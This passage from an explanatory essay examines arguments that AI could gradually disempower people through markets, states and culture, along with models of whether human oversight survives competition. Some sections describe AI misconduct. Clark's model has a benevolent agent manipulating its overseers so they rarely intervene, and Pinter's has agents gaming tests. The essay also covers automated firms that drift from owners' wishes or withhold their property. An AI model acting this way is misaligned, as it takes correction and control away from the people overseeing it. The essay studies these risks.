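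It is also uncertain which governments competition favours. In *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2017) mathematically model a contest between a state and its civil society. They conclude that states develop the greatest capacity when they remain in competition with civil society, and that despotic states develop less. If they are right, a government that used AI to free itself from its citizens might end up weaker than a rival that had to keep bargaining with them.

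However, the contest can continue only if citizens keep up their side of it. Duvenaud, Kulveit's co-author, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that liberal democracy is a historical "aberration" that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete economically and militarily. He, Acemoglu and Robinson agree that a strong society has helped states become strong. Their work leaves open whether that would still be true of a state whose soldiers, officials and taxpayers were mostly machines.

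### Ideas that no longer need human hosts

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture, which includes news, art, fashions, religions and political beliefs, as something that evolves, with some ideas and practices spreading while others fade. Until recently, an idea could spread only if people thought of it, remembered it and passed it on. This loosely limited how harmful a successful idea could be, since an idea that ruined the people who held it would usually run out of people to spread it.

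A dangerous diet illustrates this limit. Suppose each follower persuades others at a rate of three a year but becomes too ill to promote the diet after three months. Each follower then recruits an average of 0.75 others, so the diet dies out. Now suppose AI systems pick up the followers' enthusiastic posts and keep recommending the diet after the followers fall ill, which brings in another 0.5 recruits per follower. The total is now 1.25, so the diet spreads. The diet is as harmful as before, but its spread no longer depends on its followers' health.

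AI can take on every role in this process, since it can produce stories and arguments, choose who sees them and respond to them. People also have reasons to choose AI, since the entertainment it generates is cheap and can be tailored to one viewer, and an AI companion is always available. Kulveit and colleagues note that some people who have close relationships with AI systems are already trying to reduce the stigma attached to them. Each of these choices may please the person who makes it, but together they reduce people's influence on what others believe and admire.

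Cultural competition can make human-made work rare, but it seldom forces anyone to give that work up, whereas a firm that keeps losing money in a market eventually has to close. A folk song that loses nearly all its listeners can survive in an archive or among a few enthusiasts, and a family that avoids AI companions does not go bankrupt just because its neighbours have them.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument about culture requires only that whatever spreads faster becomes more common, and that what is common affects how people vote and spend. Cultural competition need not be as harsh as market competition. In his interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud went further and warned that culture could become an independent replicator, with ideas passing from machine to machine and drifting in directions hostile to people. Such ideas would do little direct harm if the machines that held them controlled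 nothing people needed, so the cultural argument is much stronger if AI has already taken over a large part of the economy or the state.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be well off and well governed, but their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to keep basic freedoms or get what they need to live.

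Economic growth can raise workers' total income even as their share of output falls. Suppose an economy's output rises from 100 to 1,000 while labour's share falls from 60 to 10 per cent. Total wages rise from 60 to 100, so workers have two-thirds more money and are better off if the prices of the things they buy have not changed.

But some prices would probably change, because people would have to compete with machines for land and energy. If land became ten times more expensive, the same workers could buy only a sixth as much of it as before. Food and housing both need land, so people could have more money and still find it harder to live. More efficient farming, cheaper energy, or rules that set land aside for people might prevent this. The economic case for absolute disempowerment depends on how far the cost of living rises compared with people's incomes, rather than on a fall in their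 share of income.

In politics, relative disempowerment could look like success. Crime might fall, public services improve and elections continue, while politicians relied on AI systems to work out which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law meant. Absolute disempowerment would begin if the state treated its citizens as a security risk or a source of delay. It might then deliberately remove people from important decisions and enforce rules they could not understand.

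Relative decline is not obviously bad. Replying to Kulveit and colleagues' announcement of the paper, Matthew Barnett pointed out that the aristocracy lost influence because of the Industrial Revolution and that most people do not regret it. He suggested that gradual, peaceful human disempowerment might also be good from an impartial point of view. The comparison is most persuasive to someone who thinks AI systems could have interests that matter as much as human ones. It is less reassuring about safety, because aristocrats who lost their privileges still lived under laws made by people who needed the same food and air, and people who lost their influence to machines could not count on the machines having the same needs.

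### Why the systems may fail to correct one another

A healthy institution could restrain an unhealthy one, since states regulate markets and public opinion restrains states. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also transmit harm. For decades, the tobacco industry used its profits to influence legislation and public attitudes to smoking. A company run largely by AI could do the same, so misalignment in the economy could spread to politics through existing channels.

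The main example in "Gradual Disempowerment" is redistribution. Suppose AI takes over most paid work and the government responds by taxing AI companies and paying every citizen an income. People could still buy what they needed. But governments that rely on taxing their citizens depend on those citizens' work and cooperation, which has helped keep governments accountable. Under this arrangement, citizens would instead depend on the government. If the state later stopped serving them, they would have little economic leverage to object, and it could threaten to cut off their income.

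Pensioners are a partial counterexample. Many live on state payments, do not work and still have considerable political power, because they vote in large numbers. However, their states need other people's work, and most working people expect to become pensioners themselves. Pensioners show that people can depend on public money and still have influence while the rest of the system is intact. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with a system in which almost nobody's work is needed.

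Other corrections could create similar problems. A government might regulate media to protect people from AI-generated manipulation, but this would give it more power over what citizens know and believe. Giving voters more control over the government would reduce that danger, but if AI had distorted voters' beliefs, those beliefs would then have more influence on the government. Each solution relies more heavily on an institution that AI is also weakening. Redistribution and regulation could still work, but only if something other than the state's need for workers and taxpayers kept it accountable.

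Correction also requires people who know how to do it. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how governments could lose such people. Systems that select information for the attention it attracts would make visible emergencies seem more urgent than slow, structural problems. A finance ministry, for example, would keep moving its analysts from long-term forecasting to the latest crisis, and those who wanted to do forecasting would leave. Human deliberation would seem slow and expensive compared with AI, so officials would delegate more, get less practice and become less able to challenge the systems' decisions.

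In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls to a point of no return within 15 to 20 years. Formal procedures for contesting decisions and a guaranteed minimum of attention to high-impact problems delay this to between 25 and 35 years but do not prevent it. The numbers come from equations Sahoo wrote, so they are not evidence about how quickly any real ministry would decline. The mechanism is more persuasive than the dates, because a right to challenge a decision is of little use if nobody has enough experience to see what is wrong with it.

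### Do competitors displace those who resist?

Kulveit and colleagues describe pressures to reduce human involvement and write that "those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not." Their argument depends heavily on this claim, because if resisters were not displaced, people who wanted to keep human influence could do so.

They give good reasons to think that resisting would be costly, but they do not estimate how costly. The size of the cost affects how quickly automated firms would come to dominate. In the earlier example of firms that use AI for purchasing, growth rates of 10 and 5 per cent gave the automated group about nine-tenths of the total within 50 years. At 5 and 4 per cent, this would take about 230 years. Governments could change the law many times in that period, although it would be shorter if the slower firms imitated the faster ones.

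In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The feedback in their scenario only makes matters worse, whereas new technologies have repeatedly provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of these revolts were often short-lived. But many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise, and screenwriters in the United States have already gone on strike for rules on its use.

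Resistance might also be uneven. Jedlička expects employees of AI companies and their suppliers, among others, to form a bloc in favour of further automation, and people who have lost work or autonomy to form one against it. He also expects regions to diverge. The European Union has a tradition of regulating markets and protecting workers, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls China's economy, so they may not follow the same path as the United States. Such divergence counts against a scenario in which disempowerment is permanent and global.

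The paper argues that automated police and surveillance could prevent open revolt, but this applies only after automation. While governments still need human police officers and companies still need human workers, people can strike, vote and refuse to cooperate. The argument therefore works only if disempowerment goes far enough before people recognise the danger and act on it. A gradual process makes this more plausible, since no single step gives people an obvious reason to revolt, but it also allows more time for opposition to build.

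The claim that resisters will be displaced is well supported for firms that compete mainly on price or speed under weak regulation. For countries it is closer to an assumption, because they can survive for a long time without being the most competitive, and they can change the rules under which firms compete within their borders. Kulveit and colleagues do not think the outcome is inevitable, since they propose measures to prevent it.

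### How well did institutions serve people before AI?

The argument starts from the claim that societal systems are "fairly aligned" with people, but there is evidence that some are not. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) examined 1,779 policy issues in the United States between 1981 and 2002, and found that when a majority of citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interest groups, the majority generally lost. People's abilities may also have been declining. According to the US National Center for Education Statistics, the share of American adults in the lowest categories of literacy rose from 19 per cent in 2017 to 28 per cent in 2023. If institutions and citizens already had these problems, they may be less able to respond to AI than the paper assumes, and researchers could mistake an older decline for an effect of AI.

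Kulveit and colleagues answer part of this challenge in a footnote. They are concerned that AI threatens whatever alignment exists, and they do not claim that present institutions are just or fully satisfy people's preferences. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the opening claim much weaker and leaves unclear how much people stand to lose.

The rest of the argument needs only the weaker claim, that institutions treat people better than they would if they had no use for them. This could be true even of a government that usually ignored the majority. Gilens and Page studied explicit alignment by comparing policies with what citizens said they wanted. A government could do badly by that measure and still maintain schools, hospitals and roads because its economy needed healthy, educated workers. People with little political influence would then have the most to lose from automation, because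 they had relied on the need for their work, rather than their votes, to protect them.

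## If every AI system obeys its owner, do people still lose influence?

If engineers solved the single/single problem, every AI system would do what its owner wanted. A firm might then need no human workers, but its systems would still carry out the wishes of its human owners. Several alignment researchers think solving this problem would remove most of the danger. Critch disagrees, and people still cite his 2021 debate with them when they discuss gradual disempowerment.

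### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) begins with software that advises managers. Managers find that the software can run their staff directly, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies also negotiate fastest. Those in materials, real estate, construction and utilities start trading with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, and together they form a "production web" that eventually needs nothing from anyone else.

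People do well at first. Goods become very cheap, and workers who lose their jobs get generous retirement packages. Low prices also make it hard to bring an antitrust case against the companies, because antitrust policy is based on preventing harm to consumers. By the time people are sure that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out.

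Critch then changes the details, but the ending is the same each time. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and governments demand detailed reports from them. Some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries either follow or fall behind.

He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends towards the same outcome whichever agents carry out its steps, even if someone disturbs one of those agents. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. Anyone can lead, and a person who wanders off will catch up. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member to stay away. In the production web, competitive pressure to produce keeps the process heading towards the same outcome.

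This changes the question Critch and Krueger asked in ARCHES. Even if researchers found a stable role for human managers, that role might matter less and less as companies grew by automating everything else. Critch therefore turned to mechanism design, the study of how to choose the rules of an interaction to produce a desired result. He proposed reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level, but said more research was needed to work out what level was tolerable in each industry. He still wanted individual systems to have strong preferences against harming people, and thought both approaches were probably necessary.

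Another of his stories raises doubts about human oversight. Two countries each threaten to annihilate the other if attacked. In one version, a machine retaliates automatically when it detects an attack. In the other, people monitor the machine and have public instructions to retaliate. A false alarm kills everyone in both versions. The instructions in the second version leave the people almost nothing to decide.

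These stories explain what a robust process would be, but they aren't evidence that one exists, because Critch wrote every version with the same ending. They also assume that companies quickly adopt whatever is most efficient, but large companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers or voters may object to the changes.

### From shared responsibility to consent

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies large-scale risks from AI by who is accountable for them. It puts the production web under "diffusion of responsibility" because no single company or government creates it. Critch and Russell also emphasise that automated companies would prefer to deal with each other because it is faster. Suppose a building project needs 20 deals, one after another. If automated companies close each deal in an hour, the deals take 20 hours. If one deal takes two days because a partner needs human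 approval, the total rises to 67 hours.

In this version, the companies' software learns its objectives by imitating human business leaders, who pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, so the systems may be copying their owners' behaviour quite faithfully. Critch and Russell compare the result to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very hard to regulate. Even in the best case they describe, shutting down the production web causes decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine. They recommend regulating algorithms in advance, much as the United States regulates food and drugs.

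Their paper also contains a story in which software harms people without taking over anything. Employers use a public algorithm to predict whether job applicants will be arrested within a year. People who resemble past offenders struggle to find work, and some steal to get by. Police use the same algorithm and watch the unemployed more closely, so they make more arrests, which seem to confirm its predictions. Employers and police get the predictions they asked for, while the harm falls on people who control neither the software nor the decisions based on it.

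By 2024 Critch had come to expect that some people would willingly accept the end of humanity. He put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 85 per cent, with 35 percentage points from losing control of one of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems. The other 50 came from what he called industrial dehumanisation, in which people avoid that initial loss of control but gradually cede the economy to machines. He thought the last deaths in that scenario would most likely occur between 2040 and 2050. He did not give a model from which others could derive these forecasts. In 2021 he had given at least a 10 per cent chance to a similar outcome, in which competing cultures gradually gave up control of their technology until humanity died out.

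He called the acceptance of machines as humanity's replacement "successionism". He expected between 1 and 10 per cent of people to tolerate this, and to gain power as the economy changed. After talking with hundreds of colleagues, he thought that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 per cent, already felt this way. These figures are impressions, not survey results, but the point does not depend on them, because an obedient system will help bring about humanity's disappearance if its owner does not mind that outcome.

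Critch's remedy was for humanity to protect industries that serve people rather than machines, such as healthcare, agriculture and education. He co-founded a healthcare company partly for this reason. One reader worried that other industries would take all the resources even if nobody automated healthcare. Critch acknowledged that his plan would work only if people kept some economic or political power, which is part of the influence it is meant to protect.

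### Where would an obedient company's profits go?

The alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Paul Christiano objected in 2021 that the systems in the production web were not aligned with their owners. Christiano pointed out that a company whose systems served its shareholders could also be fully automated, trade with other automated companies and produce just as efficiently. Competition might explain why companies in the production web invested so much, but not why their shareholders never received the returns. If oxygen were running out, a company that served people would work as hard to secure oxygen as to build factories. He also asked why an aligned automated chief executive would not tell the board what was happening.

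Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. A system that does what its owners want 99.99 per cent of the time will almost certainly fail to do so at least once in a million decisions. He imagined an automated chief executive that regularly consults its board. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without consulting it. The system warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board accepts this. Each company's board wishes the others would slow down, but the boards fail to reach an agreement.

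Christiano considered this a standard example of misalignment. A system is not serving its owners if it keeps them happy with each decision while drifting away from what they really want, or if it takes their property and will not give it back.

They also disagreed about how much a company would lose by serving people. Christiano estimated that if someone saved 95 per cent of their income when the average was 99 per cent, their share of the economy would fall by about half after the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the fall is closer to a third. On the same assumption, someone who saved 50 per cent would keep only 1 per cent of their original share. The objection therefore depends on human needs taking only a small part of income. That condition becomes easier to meet as the economy grows, because the same standard of living costs a smaller fraction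 of output.

Critch agreed that supporting people would take very few resources in the long run, but he worried about the early period, when ignoring human values might give some companies an advantage. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve those values. A group within one culture starts to care only about efficient business, and its companies grow. The other culture copies them to keep up, and the copies cooperate easily because their goals are simple. Christiano asked how the group got ahead, since people who care about human flourishing can also invest for growth. He also asked why American and Chinese manufacturers of the same product would share their knowledge, when companies that sold their knowledge would do better. Critch suggested that two monopolies might charge each other lower prices if both benefited, but he did not show why companies that cared only about production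 would be better at such deals than anyone else.

Critch agreed to call the companies "misaligned", and said that the production web as a whole would be misaligned with humanity even if each part satisfied the people it dealt with well enough to keep running. Christiano conceded that alignment comes in degrees and that aligned systems would not automatically be good at bargaining.

More importantly, Critch concedes that in the production web as he first described it, the shareholders end up with nothing and cannot recover what they own, so it is not a story about obedient AI. His explanation of why owners might knowingly accept less obedience still holds. A board that stops meeting is in the same position as a freight company that stops checking shipments because a competitor has. If every system stayed fully obedient and checking it took no time or money, the board would not face this choice.

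### Keeping capital

A related defence relies on property rights. Scott Alexander, in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, describes a version from an essay on the blog No Set Gauge, in which nobody can become rich by working once AI does all the work, including starting companies. Everyone gets roughly equally good investment advice from AI, so existing fortunes all grow at the same rate. The essay concludes that this would make inequality permanent. If it is right, though, people who own capital would not lose their share to machines.

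Millidge (2025), in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, doubts that owners could keep their share. He compares them to the feudal aristocracy, which owned most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began, but lost its dominant position within 100 to 200 years. Most aristocratic wealth was in land, while the fastest growth was in factories, canals and railways, often built by newcomers. Aristocrats could not easily have invested in everything. Even today, an index fund holds established companies and misses most start-ups.

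Landlords could take nearly all of a tenant farmer's surplus because they knew what a field would yield. They did not know what a factory on the same field would earn, so its builder kept much of the gain. Millidge expects AI systems to build up capital of their own in the same way. Even small losses of ownership would compound. If 1 per cent of ownership passed to newcomers in each round of investment, the original owners would have about half left after 69 rounds. If half passed each time, they would have about 3 per cent left after five rounds.

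Some readers objected that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. Others replied that this ignores the many noble families that lost their position. A more important difference from the AI case is that the industrialists who overtook the aristocrats were working for themselves. Another reader pointed out that with well-aligned AI, aristocrats who owned 10 per cent of the capital would also have 10 per cent of the industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them. Capital might still move between families, but it would not pass to machines unless they could own it.

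Millidge's own remedy supports this reading. He wants to prevent AI systems from copying themselves, trading and supporting themselves independently of people, but he is comfortable with agents that strictly follow human instructions. His argument shows that property rights would not be enough without obedience, but it does not show that obedience would fail. The rule that machines cannot own property may not last either. In the online discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, one of its co-authors expected limits on AI rights to be the first of several safeguards to break down.

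A reader of the same paper thought its scenario would probably end with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians in power, and could not see how the shareholders would lose their purchasing power. But people without capital could still lose their influence, even if every AI system obeyed its owner.

### AI that competes on people's behalf

People might also use AI to compete for them. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if people can later use it for whatever they decide they want. The assumption is named after a game theory proof that the second player in certain games cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could use it instead.

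Suppose people start with 99 per cent of the world's resources and unaligned AI with 1 per cent. If people's AI systems invest as effectively as the unaligned ones, people keep their 99 per cent. But people also want to spend money on their present lives. If they put only a tenth of their resources into influencing the future, and the unaligned AI puts in everything, the AI's share of influence over the future rises to about 9 per cent. Christiano regards this as a one-time loss, not the start of a decline to zero, and notes that a majority could recover some of it by taxing savers.

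The assumption can fail in several ways. AI systems and institutions are easier to build when the results they pursue are easy to check, and profit is easier to check than a good life. Groups with simple goals may also coordinate more easily. And people need food and a habitable planet, so an opponent that needs neither can threaten to destroy them.

A defender of the gradual disempowerment argument offers a simple model of this competition. Two teams of humans and AI systems start with the humans in charge, and only the team with more power at the end of the week survives. One team tells its AI to make it as powerful as possible. The other does the same but insists that its humans stay in charge. The defender predicts that the first team will win and that its humans will no longer be in power.

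A sceptic asked why only one team in the model could survive. The model also leaves out what happens to the winner's gains, and the sceptic said that handing decisions to AI is fine if people still decide how to spend the profits. If the winning team's AI were obedient, its humans could ask for their power back at the end of the week. The model therefore leads to disempowerment only if the humans cannot or will not take their power back.

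The same defender gave a reason why they might be unable to. An obedient system could tell its owner that it can build a more competitive successor, with a 90 per cent chance that the successor will be aligned. An owner who is afraid of losing might accept. After ten such upgrades with independent risks, the chance that every successor had been aligned would be only 35 per cent. Every system that made the offer would have been honest and obedient, and the owner would have chosen the risk each time.

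### AI that warns people

Obedient AI might also warn people before they lost control. The sceptic expected people to ask AI systems where different forms of government or corporate control would lead, and to reject any that would leave them powerless. They would not need to cooperate or care about humanity, because shareholders and politicians would want to protect their own power.

Critics of this view doubt that leaders are free to act on such advice. One argued that chief executives and prime ministers often serve the institutions they nominally lead, in return for money and status. An obedient AI might also tell a citizen that the government needed radical reform but refuse to help because the necessary steps were illegal. A company whose managers spent hours considering each piece of advice might lose to one that decided in seconds.

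Steven Byrnes proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which holds that an AI that satisfies people's preferences will not make them wiser. Someone who does not want to question a cherished belief can have an AI that does not challenge it, even if the belief leads to disaster. Developers could instead build systems that encourage people to think more carefully. But those systems would change what people want as well as serve it, and it is less clear that people would still control them.

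Even people who heeded the warnings might need others to act too. Carl Shulman, who joined the 2021 discussion, thought this was manageable. In 2021 the United States produced more than $20 trillion and China more than $14 trillion, out of a world total of over $130 trillion, so he thought a few governments could force companies to slow down. These governments had already avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons, and aligned AI advisers would tell their leaders that unregulated competition could kill them too. Shulman thought the United States and China might still knowingly take enormous risks, but probably would not.

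It is unclear whether more capable advisers would make agreement easier. AI diplomats might negotiate an end to an arms race, or each side's might rush to make binding threats first. Kosoy thought that people with aligned AI could ask it to design systems that cooperate better. If so, obedient AI could do some of the research on cooperation that Critch wanted, provided people asked for it before competition left them unable to use the results.

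### A benevolent system with no competitors

People could lose influence even without competition. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) considers a single AI agent whose goal really is human welfare. Killing everyone would defeat that goal, but the agent could still gain by making people less likely to overrule it, for example by influencing the officials who have the power to stop it.

In Clark's model, v is the chance that people intervene and L is how much of its goal the agent expects to lose if they do. If the agent would achieve X* without intervention, it can expect to achieve X* − vL. If v is 1 per cent and L is half of X*, halving the chance of intervention would gain the agent 0.25 per cent of X*, before subtracting the resources the attempt would use and accounting for its risks.

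The harm to the overseers might barely count against manipulating them. Suppose there are 1,000 overseers in a population of 8 billion, and the agent gives everyone's welfare equal weight. Even if the manipulation destroyed all the overseers' welfare, total welfare would fall by only 0.0000125 per cent, and the gain from manipulating them would be 20,000 times larger. The overseers would still have the formal power to stop the agent, but would rarely or never use it.

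The result depends on how the agent thinks about welfare and about its own mistakes. If living under unaccountable power harms everyone it governs, the total harm grows with the population and may outweigh the gain. An agent that believes it must never violate people's autonomy would also leave the overseers alone. Clark assumes that the agent sees no value in being corrected, but an agent that was unsure of its goal, or expected people to catch its errors, would have a reason to keep them able to intervene. If people were already very unlikely to intervene, manipulating them might not be worthwhile.

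An agent that manipulates its overseers to keep them from giving certain orders is not obedient in the ordinary sense. Clark's argument shows instead that serving people's welfare is different from following their instructions, and that an owner who asks only for an agent that serves people's welfare might get one that doesn't follow instructions. A stable arrangement with the manipulative agent could even count as a human-compatible equilibrium while leaving people with no influence.

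### When obedience would be enough

Obedience would have to last, with owners able to take back decisions they had delegated and each new system as obedient as the one before. Companies that checked their systems and provided for people would also have to avoid falling far behind their competitors. If both conditions hold, they favour the search for human-compatible equilibria, because owning a company would be a role that people could keep under competition. If keeping systems obedient puts companies far behind, the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that competitors will displace those who resist becomes much more plausible.

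The law would also have to prevent machines from owning property. This would make ownership a real-world version of the game in ARCHES that rewards only human players. Such a law would support the case for human-compatible equilibria as long as governments enforced it. Gradual disempowerment is partly a theory of why governments might stop enforcing it if they no longer needed their citizens.

Owners and governments would have to be able to agree on limits when competition pushed them all towards less control. This premise gives the most support to the research Critch and Krueger proposed, because better methods of cooperation could help make it true. Kosoy's argument weakens the case for starting that research now only if obedient AI arrives in time to do the research.

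The remaining premises concern people. Owners would have to want humanity to survive and be willing to act on warnings, and people without capital would need some other source of influence, such as a vote that governments still had reason to respect. The need for these premises supports the case for gradual disempowerment, because even perfectly obedient AI would not make them true.

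## Can competition settle where people keep a role?

Competition can change the mix of firms until it reaches an equilibrium, where the mix stops changing. Whether people still have a role at that equilibrium depends on what human oversight costs a firm and what the firm gains from it.

### One equation for both ideas

Let x be the share of the economy that belongs to firms with human oversight. Suppose oversight slows a firm's growth by c a year. Suppose also that these firms gain something when others keep oversight too, for example because customers come to trust it or the law comes to expect it. If this advantage is worth b when every firm has oversight, it is worth bx when a share x does. Firms with oversight then outgrow the others by bx − c a year, or fall behind if that number is negative, and the share changes at the rate

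dx/dt = x(1 − x)(bx − c).

This is a replicator equation, a standard tool for studying how the more successful members of a population spread. The factor x(1 − x) makes change slow when almost all firms are of the same kind. The equation is an illustration rather than a forecast, because nobody has measured b or c.

If b = 0, oversight's share declines from any starting point below 100 per cent. It falls from 90 to 10 per cent in about 220 years if c is 0.02 (two percentage points of growth a year) and in about 22 years if c is 0.20. Both results agree with Kulveit and colleagues' claim that competitors will displace those who resist.

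The cost c can have several sources. According to Schaeffer's notes in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (2025), the researcher Joe Carlsmith distinguished the cost of aligning AI systems, which can slow their development and use, from the cost of having certain values at all. Better tools could reduce the first cost, but they would not help a firm that loses business because it refuses to lie.

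With b = 0.10 and c = 0.05, oversight holds if it starts above half of the economy and vanishes if it starts below. From 60 per cent, its share rises to 90 per cent in about 75 years, and from 40 per cent it falls to 10 per cent in the same time. A country could therefore lose oversight while another with identical technology and laws keeps it, because the first began automating its management earlier.

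Oversight survives only if the share of firms that start with it is above c/b. If c rises to 0.08, that threshold is 80 per cent. If c rises above b, oversight declines even when nearly every firm has it, and the human-compatible equilibrium disappears. Better AI would probably raise c, because a firm loses more by waiting for a person's approval when its competitors close deals faster.

In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is strict if anyone who changed course alone would do worse. Universal oversight is strict when b is larger than c, because a firm that dropped it alone would save c and lose b. Having no oversight at all is strict whenever c is positive. When the dividing line is at half, an even split is also a Nash equilibrium, since no firm gains by switching, but it is not strict. A single bankruptcy could then start a shift toward either universal oversight or none.

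*The replicator equation and other game dynamics* (Cressman and Tao, 2014) reviews how equilibria relate to the states in which populations settle. A strict equilibrium is evolutionarily stable, meaning that those who follow it do better than any sufficiently small group of newcomers. The population then returns to that equilibrium after a small disturbance, by a theorem that appears in *Why multilingual, and how to keep it*, a study of language use. Under most such dynamics, only Nash equilibria can be stable in this way, but some, such as the even split, are not, according to *Heterogeneous responsiveness to environmental stimuli*. A program equilibrium could also be unstable, because it guarantees only that nobody gains by replacing a program, not that they lose.

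A large disturbance, however, could start a continuing decline in human oversight. If a recession led three-fifths of firms to suspend human review at once, the share of firms using it would drop from 100 to 40 per cent and keep falling.

### Firms that refuse to deal with others

Firms with oversight could gain an advantage by refusing to trade with firms that lack it. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) studies a similar boycott among AI farmers that have replaced people in all production. Half of them grow barley and half grow hops, and a farmer has to trade with one of the other kind to make beer. Each sends some of its beer to humans and uses the rest to acquire more farms, so farmers that give more away expand more slowly. People write the farmers' initial principles but have no control afterwards.

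Generous farmers that trade with everyone are outcompeted by selfish ones. A rule against trading with selfish farmers helps only for a while, because farmers that share but drop the rule do at least as well as those that enforce it. Once enough have dropped it, selfish farmers can spread. Chassang proves that a stricter rule is evolutionarily stable. Farmers following it share, and refuse to trade with any partner whose principles are weaker than their own in any respect, including the principle of refusing such partners.

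If strict farmers send half their beer to humans, they can withstand selfish invaders who make up less than a third of the population. Each group trades only within itself. When selfish farmers make up a share u of the population, they grow in proportion to u, and strict farmers grow in proportion to (1 − u)/2 because they give half their beer away. These rates are equal when u is one third. If strict farmers gave away only a tenth, they could withstand invaders who make up to about 47 per cent of the population.

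Selfish farmers must therefore make up a third of the population to overturn generosity, whereas generous farmers must make up two-thirds to overturn selfishness. If random changes keep occurring but are very rare, Chassang's formula implies that a population of ten farmers would all be generous only about 0.2 per cent of the time in the long run. Chassang therefore proposes a pragmatic rule, under which farmers share and exclude others only when their own kind is a large majority, and otherwise behave like selfish farmers. Under suitable conditions, a population that can switch between pragmatic and selfish farmers spends at least half its time with everyone pragmatic and sharing.

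Chassang also had an OpenAI model, gpt-6-luna, make the decisions for 100 farms over 100 rounds, and ran this game ten times for each set of starting principles. The model revised every farm's principles each round, and new farms inherited the principles of the farm that acquired them. In this version, pragmatic farmers still shared something with selfish partners.

| Starting principles | Share of beer sent to humans | Beer sent to humans | Beer produced |
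|---|---|---|---|
| Share at least half | 14% | 2,371 | 17,016 |
| Share, and refuse partners that do not | 22% | 3,412 | 15,787 |
| Share, and also refuse partners that are not selective | 27% | 3,472 | 13,034 |
| Pragmatic version of the strict rule | 33% | 4,334 | 13,162 |

Boycotts increased the share that reached people but destroyed some of the output. Sharing declined over time regardless of the starting principles. Without the pragmatic rule, sharing averaged about 6 per cent in the last 20 rounds.

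The farmers have two advantages over real firms. They can read one another's principles before trading, and none of them can make beer alone. A real firm's practices are harder to inspect, and a company that grew both barley and hops could ignore the boycott, as Chassang acknowledges. The theoretical version of the pragmatic rule would also leave people with nothing whenever its followers were in the minority, and people who need food cannot wait for that to change.

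### Machines that make too many copies

Prices might keep harmful machines in check without an organised boycott. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which the software in each machine divides the machine's output between consumer goods and copies of itself. An efficient machine makes one copy, to replace itself, and turns the rest of its output into goods for people. Occasionally a copying error produces a rogue machine that makes more than one copy. People own the firms and decide how much electricity each machine gets, so they can always unplug a rogue machine.

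If buyers know exactly what software a machine runs, the market can contain the rogue machine, because its copies sell for nothing and its owner has no reason to give it the electricity to make extra ones. If buyers know nothing about the software, the rogue gets as much electricity as any other machine and its descendants take over. The only stable outcome is then an economy in which machines make only machines and people have nothing to consume.

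The result is the same when buyers know almost everything. Suppose they can measure how many copies a machine makes to within 0.1, and they destroy all the copies whenever the reading is above 1.1, which is impossible for an efficient machine. If errors become steadily rarer towards the 0.1 limit, a rogue that makes 1.01 copies is caught only about 0.5 per cent of the time. Its line grows by a factor of 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, per generation and doubles in about 140 generations. A rogue that makes 1.05 copies is caught 12.5 per cent of the time, so its line shrinks. More accurate measurements would stop the larger deviations, but some smaller deviation could always spread. Ely and Szentes prove that human consumption falls to zero in the only stable equilibrium unless the measurements are perfect.

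The proof works only if very small deviations are almost undetectable. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, the rogue that makes 1.01 copies would be detected 5 per cent of the time and its line would shrink. Buyers in the model also rely on a single reading, but averaging the readings of a thousand related machines could reveal a much smaller deviation. The model is a better reason to worry about slow drift than to expect consumption to fall to zero.

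*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) keeps the AI systems' aims fixed instead of letting them evolve, and finds that prices restrain misbehaviour. In Pinter's model, a firm's AI agent values both profit and apparent achievements, such as passing a test without doing the intended work, and it diverts some of its computing capacity to the latter. When agents in general divert more, they do less of the useful work that makes employees productive. Firms then want fewer employees, so wages fall and each remaining unit of useful AI work becomes more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to divert less.

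Pinter also assumes that diversion raises the risk of a loss that affects every firm. This added risk makes useful work less rewarding and can produce two equilibria, one with little diversion and one with a lot. When Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible numbers, their central estimates implied a single equilibrium with fairly little diversion. This is weak evidence because nobody has measured the quantities being estimated.

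In an extension of the model, firms can pay to verify what their agents do. Verification lowers the shared risk even for firms that verify nothing, so it does not help careful firms outgrow careless ones. Oversight can be good for everyone and still decline, because b includes only the benefits that careless firms miss.
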